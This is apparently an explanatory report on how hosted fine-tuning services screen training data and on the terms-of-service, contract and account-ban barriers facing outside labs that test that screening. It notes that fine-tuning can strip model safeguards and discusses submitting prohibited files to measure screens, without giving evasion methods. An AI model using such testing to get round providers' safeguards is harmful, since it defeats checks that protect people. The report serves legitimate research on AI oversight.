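# Terms-of-service and legal barriers to independent testing of fine-tuning services

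## How fine-tuning services screen training data and how outsiders test them

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. An insurer might fine-tune a general chatbot on a few hundred of its own claim summaries so that the chatbot writes new ones in the company's format. Several AI and cloud companies sell this as a hosted service, in which the customer supplies the data and the provider trains the customised model and runs it on its own computers. A customer could also supply data that would make the model harmful, so providers forbid such data in their terms of service and screen for it. An outsider has to upload forbidden data to test how well the screening works, and so risks losing their account, facing a claim for breach of contract and, on some readings, incurring liability under anti-hacking law.

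A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that turn a prompt into a reply. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with the reply the customer wants. According to Google Cloud, training then adjusts the weights to minimise the difference between the model's predictions and those replies. The datasets can be tiny. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

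Research since 2023 has shown that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports this both for a closed model behind a hosted service and for a model with downloadable weights. It also reports that no mitigation available at the time was guaranteed to prevent it. How much a given provider's screening catches therefore has to be measured.

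### One job, from upload to serving

The customer uploads a file of training examples, usually one conversation per line, picks a base model and a training method, and starts the fine-tuning job. The provider's software first checks that the file has the right format.

Services then screen the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives the clearest public account of this step, for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. Before training starts, an automated check looks through the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, quoted a rejection that gave the harm type (violence), a count of 70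 and the line numbers of samples. Ayala's organisation needed those lines to train a classifier. It already had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on deployed models, but the training check still stopped the job. Approval at one stage evidently does not carry over to another, so a researcher may need more than one exemption.

OpenAI also blocks files, but with less explanation. One customer posted the error message in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The message lists two possible reasons without specifying which applied: too many examples violate the usage policies, or the file is meant to produce outputs that do.

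If the file passes, training runs. A log in another forum thread, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, shows the timing of one GPT-4.1 mini job. OpenAI's system validated the files in seven seconds, started the job three seconds later and produced the new model after about 47 minutes.

The provider then checks how the model behaves before the customer can use it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm. OpenAI assesses it in 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many examples fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories fell short. Microsoft records only whether the model is deployable, and it doesn't charge for a job that fails on safety at either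 stage.

Once a model passes, the customer can send it prompts as with any other model, and monitoring can continue during use. On Amazon Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon's cloud company AWS, automated systems may look for activity that violates Amazon's terms or the model developer's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, departs from this pattern. The customer writes the training procedure, and the company supplies the computing power. According to the *Tinker* documentation, customers can also download the finished model's weights and run it elsewhere. The company cannot monitor how a model is used when it runs elsewhere.

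### Why the test needs files that the provider forbids

An outsider testing a service's screening wants to know what share of *prohibited* files it rejects, and the direct way to estimate that share is to submit some. Submitting only harmless files can't distinguish perfect screening from no screening, because a service with either would accept them all.

A university lab might submit 200 files, each of which breaks the provider's usage policy, to measure what share the service rejects. If the service rejects 180, the estimate is 90 per cent. If the lab treats the files as a random sample of the kind of misuse it cares about, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 85 to 93 per cent. With 18 rejections out of 20 files, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 70 to 97 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a good screen from a mediocre one. To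 get a more precise estimate, the lab has to submit more files and so break the provider's rules more often.

The lab also needs to upload some harmless files for comparison, which breaks no rule, because a service that rejected every file would score 200 out of 200.

A service can block a file before training or block the model after training, and a lab that counts these together can't tell which check caught the problem. A job can also fail without being rejected. The GPT-4.1 mini job in the log above finished training and then failed during the safety evaluation because of an internal error, after three attempts. Counting that failure as a rejection would overstate how well the service's checks work.

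To find out whether the check on finished models works, the lab has to let the service train on the files that got past the data check. The experiment may therefore create harmful models on the provider's machines, and the lab could query them if the check on finished models also failed. A provider has a reasonable interest in controlling that risk, whether or not it should have the right to forbid the test.

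The lab probably could not avoid all this by working out from published information what the screen would do. The customer with the rejected file had first run every training example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them. That is one person's report, but it suggests that the fine-tuning screen differs from the public tool. OpenAI's guides mention a predefined threshold for each category but give no figures. The screen may also change over time. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained of having the same dataset blocked a month later. If that is typical, even a careful measurement describes a service only on a particular date, and the lab would have to repeat it with another round of prohibited uploads.

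### Where the lab meets a contract, an account control or a statute

An outside lab testing a fine-tuning service agrees to a contract before it uploads any data. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), a customer accepts the agreement by clicking or by using the service, and is responsible for every dataset it uploads. On Amazon Bedrock, the lab is subject to both Amazon's terms and the model maker's.

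A tester likely first breaches the terms of service when uploading the first prohibited file. The upload also raises statutory questions, including whether using a service against its terms can count as unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal anti-hacking law, and whether the file's content is itself illegal to possess or send.

Account controls begin when the screening flags something. To the provider, a lab sending 200 prohibited files looks much like a customer trying to build a harmful model, so the provider may suspend the account long before the lab sends the last file. The lab would then have a smaller sample than it planned and no way to enlarge it.

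The contract matters again when the testing lab compares services and writes up the results. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, restricts use of its service for benchmarking.

Money and time are minor obstacles by comparison. Microsoft does not bill for jobs that fail for safety reasons, and even if all 200 files were accepted, training on them one after another at 47 minutes each would take under a week.

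### Testing on one's own machines

Researchers can study fine-tuning without going through a provider's screening or account controls by using open-weight models. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and train on their own hardware. The lab could train such a model on all 200 files without having an account that a provider could suspend.

For some questions this method is good, maybe the best. The lab can see how a given kind of data changes a model's behaviour, repeat the experiment as often as it likes, and publish enough detail for others to check it. It can also write its own filter and measure how many of the 200 files the filter catches.

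Training a downloaded open-weight model does not show how a hosted service screens, because the provider's data check, its check on finished models and its thresholds all stay on the provider's computers. A lab that trains such a model on 200 prohibited files can measure the resulting model, but not the share of the files that Microsoft or Google would have rejected. The lab also cannot test the closed models that these companies host this way, because their weights are not available to download.

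Local testing can be limited by hardware and usage rules. Large models need substantial hardware, though small open-weight models are much easier to handle. The full-precision release of Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, requires 2 terabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Rules can also apply to testers without an account. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) is written to bind anyone who downloads or uses the weights it covers. It forbids removing a model's built-in protections in order to generate prohibited content, which could affect labs that test how safeguards fail.

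### Which services outsiders can still use

The 200-file test needs a fine-tuning service that will accept the lab as a customer, and by December 2026 OpenAI, one of the best-known, no longer would. OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never run fine-tuning from creating jobs. On 2 July it extended the restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will extend it to the remaining active customers.

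Customers' existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will shut down two of the three models in its supervised fine-tuning guide, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A lab with an active account has about a month left to start jobs, and then barely a week to study any models fine-tuned from these two. A lab new to fine-tuning cannot test OpenAI's own service or repeat earlier published experiments on it.

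OpenAI's models may still be available for fine-tuning through Microsoft Azure. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini as generally available for fine-tuning, along with previews of several open-weight models. That list is seven months old, and new customers may not have access to every model on it. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, offered continued training on those two models to "current customers". Tests on Azure would measure Microsoft's screening, which may differ from OpenAI's.

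Google has been moving in the opposite direction from OpenAI. On 20 November 2026 it made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The release does not cover the Gemini 4 models that Google launched the same month.

Amazon Bedrock offers a wide choice of mostly older models. In mid-2026 AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, a range of Meta's Llama 3 models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Amazon has also added newer open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the Qwen family, for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model learns from feedback on several possible responses to each prompt. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*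 (2026) describes the data for this as a small set of prompts. The lab would have to redesign its test, because much of what the model learns comes from how the customer scores the responses, and the prompts alone might look harmless or harmful for the wrong reasons.

The French company Mistral AI has nearly left the self-serve fine-tuning market. Its *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* marks the fine-tuning feature as deprecated and no longer actively supported. In March 2026 the company launched Forge, a training platform. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* presents it as a product for enterprises and governments, so a university lab that wants to run a test with 200 prohibited files is probably not the intended customer.

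Tinker is the easiest service to access. It opened to everyone on 12 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and Thinking Machines Lab ended the waiting list in its *Tinker* announcement. The service covers open-weight models from 1 billion to over 1 trillion parameters, so a lab can use it to train models far too large for its own machines. But the lab may not learn much about screening, because it is unclear whether Tinker screens uploads at all. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to review customers' data, by automated or manual means, but expressly takes on no obligation to do so.

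## What providers' terms forbid

A lab that opens an account with a fine-tuning service agrees to follow the provider's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. AI developers choose those uses themselves and put the list in their terms of service or model licences, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a post from the Stanford research centre CRFM. All ten leading developers that the centre examined in 2023 published such rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, so a tester could usually find out what was forbidden but not what would happen after a breach.

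### How a web page becomes a contractual duty

Under the May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract with businesses and developers, a customer accepts by clicking "I agree" or by using the service. The agreement incorporates OpenAI's policies by reference and forbids any use that violates them. If OpenAI adds a rule to its usage policy, customers become contractually bound by it without signing anything new. OpenAI has to give reasonable notice, which can be a post on its website, and it treats continued use as acceptance. Later updates mostly do not apply to order forms that both sides signed, so a university with a negotiated contract may be working under an older policy than a lab that signed up online.

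A newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on a website that archives companies' terms, quotes half a dozen clauses from the new version, including those on refunds and indirect damages. The quoted clauses match the May 2025 wording.

If OpenAI's documents conflict, the order form ranks first and the usage policy last. A lab could therefore negotiate an order form that permits testing, which would override the public ban. A small customer probably has little leverage to negotiate this.

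Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also incorporate a usage policy. They require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including about their identity and their use of the service. A lab that received such a request during a test would have to explain what it was doing or breach another term.

Both companies require anyone who accepts the terms for an organisation to have legal authority to bind it. A doctoral student who accepts them on a university's behalf may lack that authority, and a dispute could then begin with the question of whether the student or the university is the customer.

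### What a breach allows the provider to do

A provider's quickest response to a violation is suspension. OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates the agreement or its policies, without warning if reasonably necessary. Ending OpenAI's contract for breach takes longer, because the breach must be material and the customer has 30 days after written notice to cure it. It isn't obvious how a lab would cure a past upload, beyond deleting the files and stopping. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking its rules. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to suspend or terminate access to Tinker at any time without notice.

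A testing lab can lose data along with its account. Thinking Machines Lab normally gives departing customers 30 days to download their data and model weights, but it doesn't promise this to customers it terminates for breach. A testing lab that hadn't already saved its fine-tuned models could lose the evidence its experiment was meant to produce. OpenAI may keep offending files after it closes an account, and may share information about them where the law requires or where it reasonably needs to protect its services or other people.

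The customer may also lose prepaid credit, though for a lab running a few hundred small jobs this is probably the least serious consequence. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) make credit non-refundable except where the law requires a refund, and allow OpenAI to terminate the balance along with the account. Anthropic's *Credit Terms* also rule out refunds, and Thinking Machines Lab gives them only where the law requires it.

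The provider could also claim damages for losses the breach caused. Both OpenAI and Anthropic cap most liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a lab that had spent $2,000 in that time would ordinarily owe no more than $2,000. Anthropic also excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI excludes them too, but not when the customer breaches the agreement's list of restrictions, which includes the duty to follow the usage policy. OpenAI also lifts the cap for "willful misconduct", so a lab that uploaded 200 files knowing that OpenAI forbade them might have to argue that the term means something worse than a deliberate breach.

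The largest open-ended risk is indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider sues it. Customers of both companies promise to cover claims related to their data or to use that breaks the rules, and the cap doesn't apply. If one of the 200 files contained somebody's private messages and that person sued OpenAI, the lab would owe OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. A lab owes nothing under the indemnity unless an outsider makes a claim, and it can reduce the risk a good deal by writing its own examples.

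OpenAI also promises to cover its customers if someone sues them over copyright in a model's output. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses that protection if it disabled or ignored relevant safety features, or had no right to use its fine-tuning files to generate the output.

Breaking these terms would not in itself make the lab's upload a crime. A contract creates duties between its parties, and the usual remedy for a breach is compensation or a court order to stop. California law, which governs both companies' contracts with US customers, does not generally allow punitive damages for breach of contract. A crime is an offence that a legislature has defined and the state prosecutes, so a company can't create one through its usage policy. The upload could still be a crime if it met the definition of an offence such as fraud or, on a disputed view, hacking.

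### What OpenAI means by "unsolicited safety testing"

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibits anyone from using the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI defines neither term. The same list of prohibited uses includes threats, harassment, weapons and real-money gambling.

Both phrases date at the latest from the October 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October. They also appear in a copy printed on 3 October, so OpenAI had posted the text weeks before it took effect. OpenAI's changelog describes the revision only as a universal set of policies across its products and does not mention testing.

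The ban on unsolicited safety testing could cover uninvited tests of OpenAI's own models and filters. "Safety testing" usually means checking an AI model for harmful behaviour, whereas people who probe computer networks for weaknesses tend to call their work security testing. The next item on the list also concerns OpenAI's own safeguards. If OpenAI meant this, the lab may not run the 200-file test unless OpenAI has invited it to.

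OpenAI might instead have meant to ban using its tools to test somebody else's systems uninvited, for example by having a model probe a hospital's network. The list comes under a heading about protecting people, and a few lines earlier it bans breaching "another's system or property". OpenAI also wrote "our" before "safeguards" but not before "safety testing". If the ban concerns only other people's systems, it does not apply to a lab testing OpenAI's screening.

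The wording seems to fit tests of OpenAI's own systems better than tests of other people's, because a ban on testing other people's systems would add little to the ban on breaching them, except that it would cover probing that stopped short of a breach. But the wording allows both readings, and a cautious university lawyer would assume that it covers both kinds of test.

The ban on circumventing safeguards is narrower, because it covers only getting round them. If the lab submits a plainly prohibited file and the screen rejects it, the lab has not circumvented anything. If the screen accepts the file, OpenAI could call that circumvention, and the lab could reply that it submitted the file openly and it passed OpenAI's own check. Disguising a file to get it past the screen would clearly break the ban, and would also break the Services Agreement, which forbids bypassing "protective measures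 or safety mitigations". A copy of OpenAI's agreement that the reseller Carahsoft held in May 2026 has the same wording.

The current policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission does not lift the ban on unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI put it in the part of the policy on training other models, where it applies "within these boundaries", meaning the limits on using OpenAI's models to help build substitutes for them. It seems meant to reassure users that those limits don't prevent ordinary evaluation. The permission is also ambiguous in the same way as the ban, since using OpenAI's models for "model evaluation" could mean having one of them grade another company's model. A lab can rely on it fairly comfortably when measuring how well a fine-tuned model answers tax questions, but not when sending 200 prohibited files.

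#### Asking OpenAI for approval

The 2026 policy has a clause on approved uses that the October 2025 version lacked. OpenAI may grant "specific partners" case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions" if it judges a forbidden use beneficial and the safeguards adequate. It considers the partner's identity, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An approval may require written terms and covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

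A lab could apply to OpenAI for an exception to run its test, but OpenAI does not say whether exceptions can cover the ban on safety testing. The only example it gives is national security, intelligence and law enforcement, and it sets no deadline for an answer. A second lab that wanted to replicate the results would need its own approval.

The clause would also make testing less independent, because OpenAI would choose the testers and know about the test in advance. An approved study could still be valuable if its terms left the lab free to publish, but it would be weaker evidence of how the service treats a customer OpenAI isn't expecting.

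An approved lab couldn't freely share its access with other testers. OpenAI requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, and it forbids customers from sharing login credentials between users.

### Anthropic, Thinking Machines and Mistral

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is clearer about whose systems it protects. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It forbids intentionally bypassing the guardrails in Anthropic's products "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and gives instructing the model to produce harmful outputs as an example. An outside tester therefore needs permission in advance, but Anthropic does not explain in the policy how to get it.

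Anthropic has an exception for security research, but it probably doesn't help independent testers. It applies only to the section on hacking computer systems, and covers research on systems the tester owns or operates, research authorised by the system's owner, and work within an official bug bounty or disclosure policy. A lab testing Anthropic's safeguards doesn't own them, so it would still have to ask Anthropic for authorisation. Anthropic also runs verification programmes that adjust its safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but these seem to be for people whose ordinary work sets off the safeguards, rather than for people who want to measure them.

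Two of Anthropic's other rules affect how a lab could design a test. Users may not spread activity across several accounts to avoid detection, or return under another account after being banned. They also may not use Claude's outputs to train an AI model without authorisation. A lab that had Claude write its training examples, even harmless ones, could therefore breach Anthropic's policy while testing another company's service. OpenAI's corresponding ban covers models intended as substitutes for its own, and a handful of test models would hardly count as substitutes.

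Tinker customers are responsible for their datasets, including whether using them complies with the law and respects other people's rights. Thinking Machines Lab's terms are also unusually strict about secrecy. They classify "all Services", and the agreement itself, as the company's confidential information. Customers may use this information only for purposes within the agreement, and may show it only to staff and contractors who need it. Read literally, this could stop a lab from publishing how Tinker treated its 200 files, in addition to the restriction on benchmarking. But the terms make an exception for public knowledge, and the agreement is on a public website, so the clause can't be as broad as it appears.

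Mistral AI bans attempts to discover the algorithms, weights or systems underlying its products, in a clause that ConductAtlas quotes. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid reverse engineering. A lab that only counts a screen's rejections learns little about how the screen works, so it probably doesn't violate these clauses. A study that tried to reconstruct the provider's thresholds would be harder to defend.

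### When one company's model runs on another's cloud

A lab that fine-tunes Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock has to follow both companies' policies. Anthropic's usage policy applies to everyone who uses Claude through a cloud provider, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also require customers to follow the cloud provider's policies. The terms class fine-tuning data as customer content, so the indemnity for customers' data covers the 200 files.

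Anthropic has written rules for customers' files on Bedrock, but it generally can't see those files because its technology there does not give it access to customers' inputs or outputs. Anthropic may, however, keep and review data for certain models it designates. Amazon runs the automated systems that might detect a breach.

Permission from one company might not bind the other. Even if Anthropic authorised the test, Amazon could still find that the files broke its own policies. The lab would also need Anthropic's authorisation to bypass Claude's guardrails, even with Amazon's agreement. To be safe, the lab needs both permissions in writing, and either company can stop the project by refusing or not replying.

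The same structure applies when a customer uses Claude on Google's cloud. A lab that fine-tunes Gemini there is in a simpler position, since Google both makes the model and runs the service.

On Tinker, each model from an outside developer comes with that developer's terms, in a separate agreement to which Thinking Machines Lab is not a party. A lab comparing models from five outside developers might have to comply with six sets of terms, Tinker's own and one from each developer. A separate model policy covers Thinking Machines Lab's own models and prevails over the Tinker terms if the two conflict.

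### What the lab may do with its 200 files

The harmless comparison files are the easiest part of the project to justify. But if OpenAI's ban covers tests of its own systems, the project's purpose is forbidden, and uploading even harmless files for it might technically violate the terms.

A few acts are clearly off limits without permission:

- disguising prohibited files so that they get past OpenAI's or Anthropic's checks
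- prompting a Claude model, fine-tuned or not, to produce harmful outputs in order to test its guardrails
- opening a new Anthropic account after a ban

OpenAI and Anthropic ban all material that sexualises children, including files used for research, and report what they find to the authorities.

Openly uploading the 200 prohibited files, which is the core of the experiment, is harder to classify. On OpenAI's service, the lab could reasonably argue that the policy forbids using the service *for* violence or fraud, and that it is using the service to measure a filter. But in its error message for blocked files, OpenAI treats training examples as capable of violating the usage policies, whatever the customer's reason for uploading them. Given this and the ban on unsolicited safety testing, the upload is probably a breach.

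For Claude, the lab could argue that Anthropic's example is about instructing a model, which isn't quite the same as uploading a file. Anthropic's commercial terms weaken this argument by providing that "including" does not limit a list to the examples given. Training a model to produce harmful outputs is also close enough to instructing it to do so that the lab would probably lose.

Publishing the results is probably allowed, with some complications. Under OpenAI's Services Agreement, neither side may make a public statement about its relationship with the other without written permission. The clause is most likely about marketing, but a paper that describes the lab's account with OpenAI contains such a statement. Anthropic's publicity clause puts no such limit on the customer. Permission to publish is most doubtful for Tinker, because of its clauses on confidentiality and benchmarking.

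### Why providers want these clauses

OpenAI gives no specific reason in its policy for banning unsolicited safety testing, but other providers' terms suggest some general ones. Anthropic describes its policy as a way to prevent its products from contributing to real-world harm, and Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to suspend a customer whose activity could expose the company to liability. If a provider exempted anyone who claimed to be doing research, people with worse intentions would make the same claim. Testing can also create harmful models, and a careless publication could help others make more.

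These are good reasons for a provider to want to know who is testing and how they will contain the results, but weaker reasons for letting the provider alone decide whether to allow testing, since it has a commercial interest in keeping poor screening from being discovered. Requiring testers to give notice and take set precautions would address most of the same concerns.

### Whether the clauses would hold up

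US courts routinely enforce terms that a customer accepted by clicking, so a lab is unlikely to avoid them by arguing that it never read them. It has better arguments about particular clauses.

A lab facing a claim over "unsolicited safety testing" could argue that the wording is unclear. In California, if the other rules of interpretation leave a term uncertain, courts read it against the party that wrote it. This rule would help the lab, though less so against Anthropic, whose commercial terms provide that neither party counts as the drafter.

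The provider would also have to prove a loss. Processing two hundred files takes some computing time and perhaps a few hours of staff time. If the lab published a poor rejection rate, OpenAI might claim for lost business, but the lab could reply that customers left because the screening was weak. A claim worth a few hundred dollars is hardly worth bringing, but the possibility of one may still worry a university's lawyers.

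The lab's most ambitious argument is that a ban on safety testing is against the public interest. Courts can refuse to enforce terms that are grossly one-sided or contrary to public policy. In 2003 a New York court barred the software company Network Associates from using a licence term that forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. But the court based its decision on the term being deceptive, so the case does not settle whether a plainly worded ban would stand. A fine-tuning provider could also argue that its customer is an organisation, which courts tend to protect less than a consumer, and that it has a legitimate interest in who trains harmful models on its machines. The lab would probably have a better chance of defeating a ban on publishing than a ban on uploading prohibited files.

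Answers may come slowly because OpenAI and Anthropic both send most disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. Arbitrators' rulings are usually confidential and don't bind anyone in later cases, so a win for one lab would do little to help the next. Both companies keep the right to seek a court order in some circumstances, and OpenAI can do so to stop unauthorised use of its services.

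Even if an arbitrator struck down the ban on testing, the lab might not get its account back. The rest of the contract would survive, so Anthropic could still end it without a reason on 30 days' notice, and Thinking Machines Lab could end its contract at any time.

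## Screening blocks, account bans and their effect on research

A provider runs the service, so it can enforce its terms without an arbitrator by cutting off a customer. Enforcement usually starts with a rejected file and can end with a whole organisation losing access. A lab testing the screening wants rejections because each one is a data point, but losing access can end its experiment.

### From a rejected file to a closed account

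After a job fails on Azure, Microsoft asks the customer to fix or review the training data and try again. Customers can't change the thresholds for either of Microsoft's safety checks. OpenAI suggests using the results of its check on the finished model to decide what to improve before retraining. Both companies write these guides as if the customer has made an honest mistake, and the guides don't mention account penalties.

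OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists common causes of warnings, including content that violates its policies, attempts to get round safety filters, and "excessive or abnormal usage patterns". A lab sending 200 prohibited files could set off a warning on more than one of these grounds. OpenAI describes a warning as a notice, not a suspension, but continued violations can lead to permanent deactivation. For customers of its programming interface (API), Anthropic bases warnings on violations across the entire account, so violations in a lab's test and in a colleague's unrelated work on the same account would count together.

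OpenAI's clearest public timetable for suspension applies to prompts, not training files. Under checks OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. If a business labels requests by individual user, OpenAI can block one user instead, but it cannot currently reverse such a block. It uses these individual blocks for suspicious biology and chemistry activity. For suspicious cybersecurity traffic, it may temporarily revoke access to certain models.

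OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. If a violation does lead to a warning, OpenAI gives the customer a deadline to respond and may deactivate the account if the customer doesn't.

No provider seems to publish how many rejected training files lead to a warning or a ban. A lab planning 200 uploads can't tell in advance whether it will be able to send 20 or all 200, and the contracts allow providers to suspend accounts without warning.

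OpenAI lets banned customers appeal. It asks for account details and any relevant context, so a lab can explain its research, but it does not list research as a ground for reinstatement. Anthropic also has an appeal form, and members of an organisation it has put on hold can request a review.

Most appeals against Anthropic's account bans fail. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026, so about 11 per cent of appeals succeeded. In the previous half-year, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and overturned 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals, or about 3 per cent. These counts cover all users and all reasons for a ban, including opening an account from an unsupported country. A university with a documented research plan might do much better than the average appellant, but it might not,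 because it would be admitting to the uploads.

### Harmless files that get blocked

Customers also complain that the screens block legitimate data. The reports below are anecdotes from people frustrated enough to post on a forum, and outsiders can't inspect their files.

The case closest to research is in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. An academic wanted to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, using examples that contained some crude language. OpenAI's screen blocked the file. Support staff suggested removing the problematic examples, but the academic replied that the new model would then not be comparable with others in the study. The screen also blocked a public benchmark dataset of political tweets that the academic tried next. An email asking OpenAI to exempt the dataset had gone unanswered for almost three weeks. A later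 post mentions a month without a reply from either the researcher access team or the safety team.

Other customers had no obvious reason to expect a block. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 complained that OpenAI had flagged a $500 job for harassment, though the data only taught the model a specialised programming language. OpenAI later said through its support system that it had never charged for the failed job. The data that Azure rejected for Ayala's classifier, by contrast, probably did contain violence.

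Some of these reports also suggest that a test result may not generalise. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* could train GPT-3.5 on a dataset that OpenAI rejected for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, so a rejection rate measured on one base model may not hold for another. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini on an old dataset with the same settings, and the new model failed the OpenAI safety check that the earlier one had passed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again.

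Vague error messages left customers in the political-discourse thread unable to find out which lines had caused the rejection, so several resubmitted altered or partial files until something passed. They were trying to salvage honest projects, but in OpenAI's logs their resubmissions would look a lot like attempts to find gaps in the screen.

### Suspensions and deterrence among researchers

The main evidence about researchers comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). ("Red teaming" here means attacking an AI system to find its flaws.) The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. It omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check what the researchers did or whether any of the suspensions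 involved fine-tuning.

The only case the safe harbor paper describes involves an image generator. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a film artist, had shown that Midjourney's model would produce close copies of copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is a first-hand account from one side of the dispute.

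Longpre and colleagues also describe several ways in which the fear of suspension and uncertainty about the rules affect research:

- Researchers delay or narrow their work, and many wait to see what happens to whoever goes first.
- Some choose milder problems over more dangerous ones, because a milder test is less likely to cause trouble.
- Some share results only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce and can delay disclosure.
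- People with connections at a company seem more likely to get into its access programme, while others may hear nothing back.

These themes came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do this kind of research. The authors call the sample imperfect because it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. This omission probably makes deterrence look rarer than it is. On the other hand, the authors were arguing for a reform, picked the themes themselves, and don't say how many people reported each one. The paper is therefore good evidence that deterrence exists, but it is of little use for estimating how common it is.

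Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement in 2024 as often lax. They cite three papers from 2023 on removing safeguards through companies' own fine-tuning services, so at least some researchers did this work and published it. Others preferred Meta's Llama models, partly because they could test them on their own machines without risking an account ban.

A more recent example is *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which studied how the wording of instructions changes what red teaming finds. The researchers used 22,500 attack prompts against five open-weight models whose licences allowed it, then repeated the work on one company's closed model, for which they had authorised access. They asked several other companies for permission to test closed models, got no response, and left those models out. Four of the researchers worked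 at Google, so requests can go unanswered even when they come from people at a well-known company.

The main findings also held on the one closed model, which suggests that the missing permissions narrowed the study more than they weakened its conclusions. Nobody banned the researchers, and they were sending prompts rather than training data. But a lab studying the screening on one company's service can't switch to another company's model if its request for permission goes unanswered.

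Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news article, describes security researchers switching from American models to open models, some of them Chinese. They complained that guardrails got in the way of their work, which is a different problem from losing an account.

There seems to be no larger survey of researchers since 2024, and no public account of a provider banning a lab for testing a fine-tuning service. The lack of public accounts could mean that such bans are rare, but it could equally mean that few labs have tried such testing, or that banned labs have kept quiet in the hope of getting their accounts back.

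### How a ban weakens the estimate

If the screen rejects every prohibited file the lab sends, the lab can put an upper limit on how often the screen accepts such files, but it can't conclude that the screen never does.

Let *p* be the share of such files that the screen would accept. The chance that it rejects *n* files in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, because with any higher acceptance rate an unbroken run of rejections would be rarer still. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

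*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Files sent, all rejected | Upper bound on the acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

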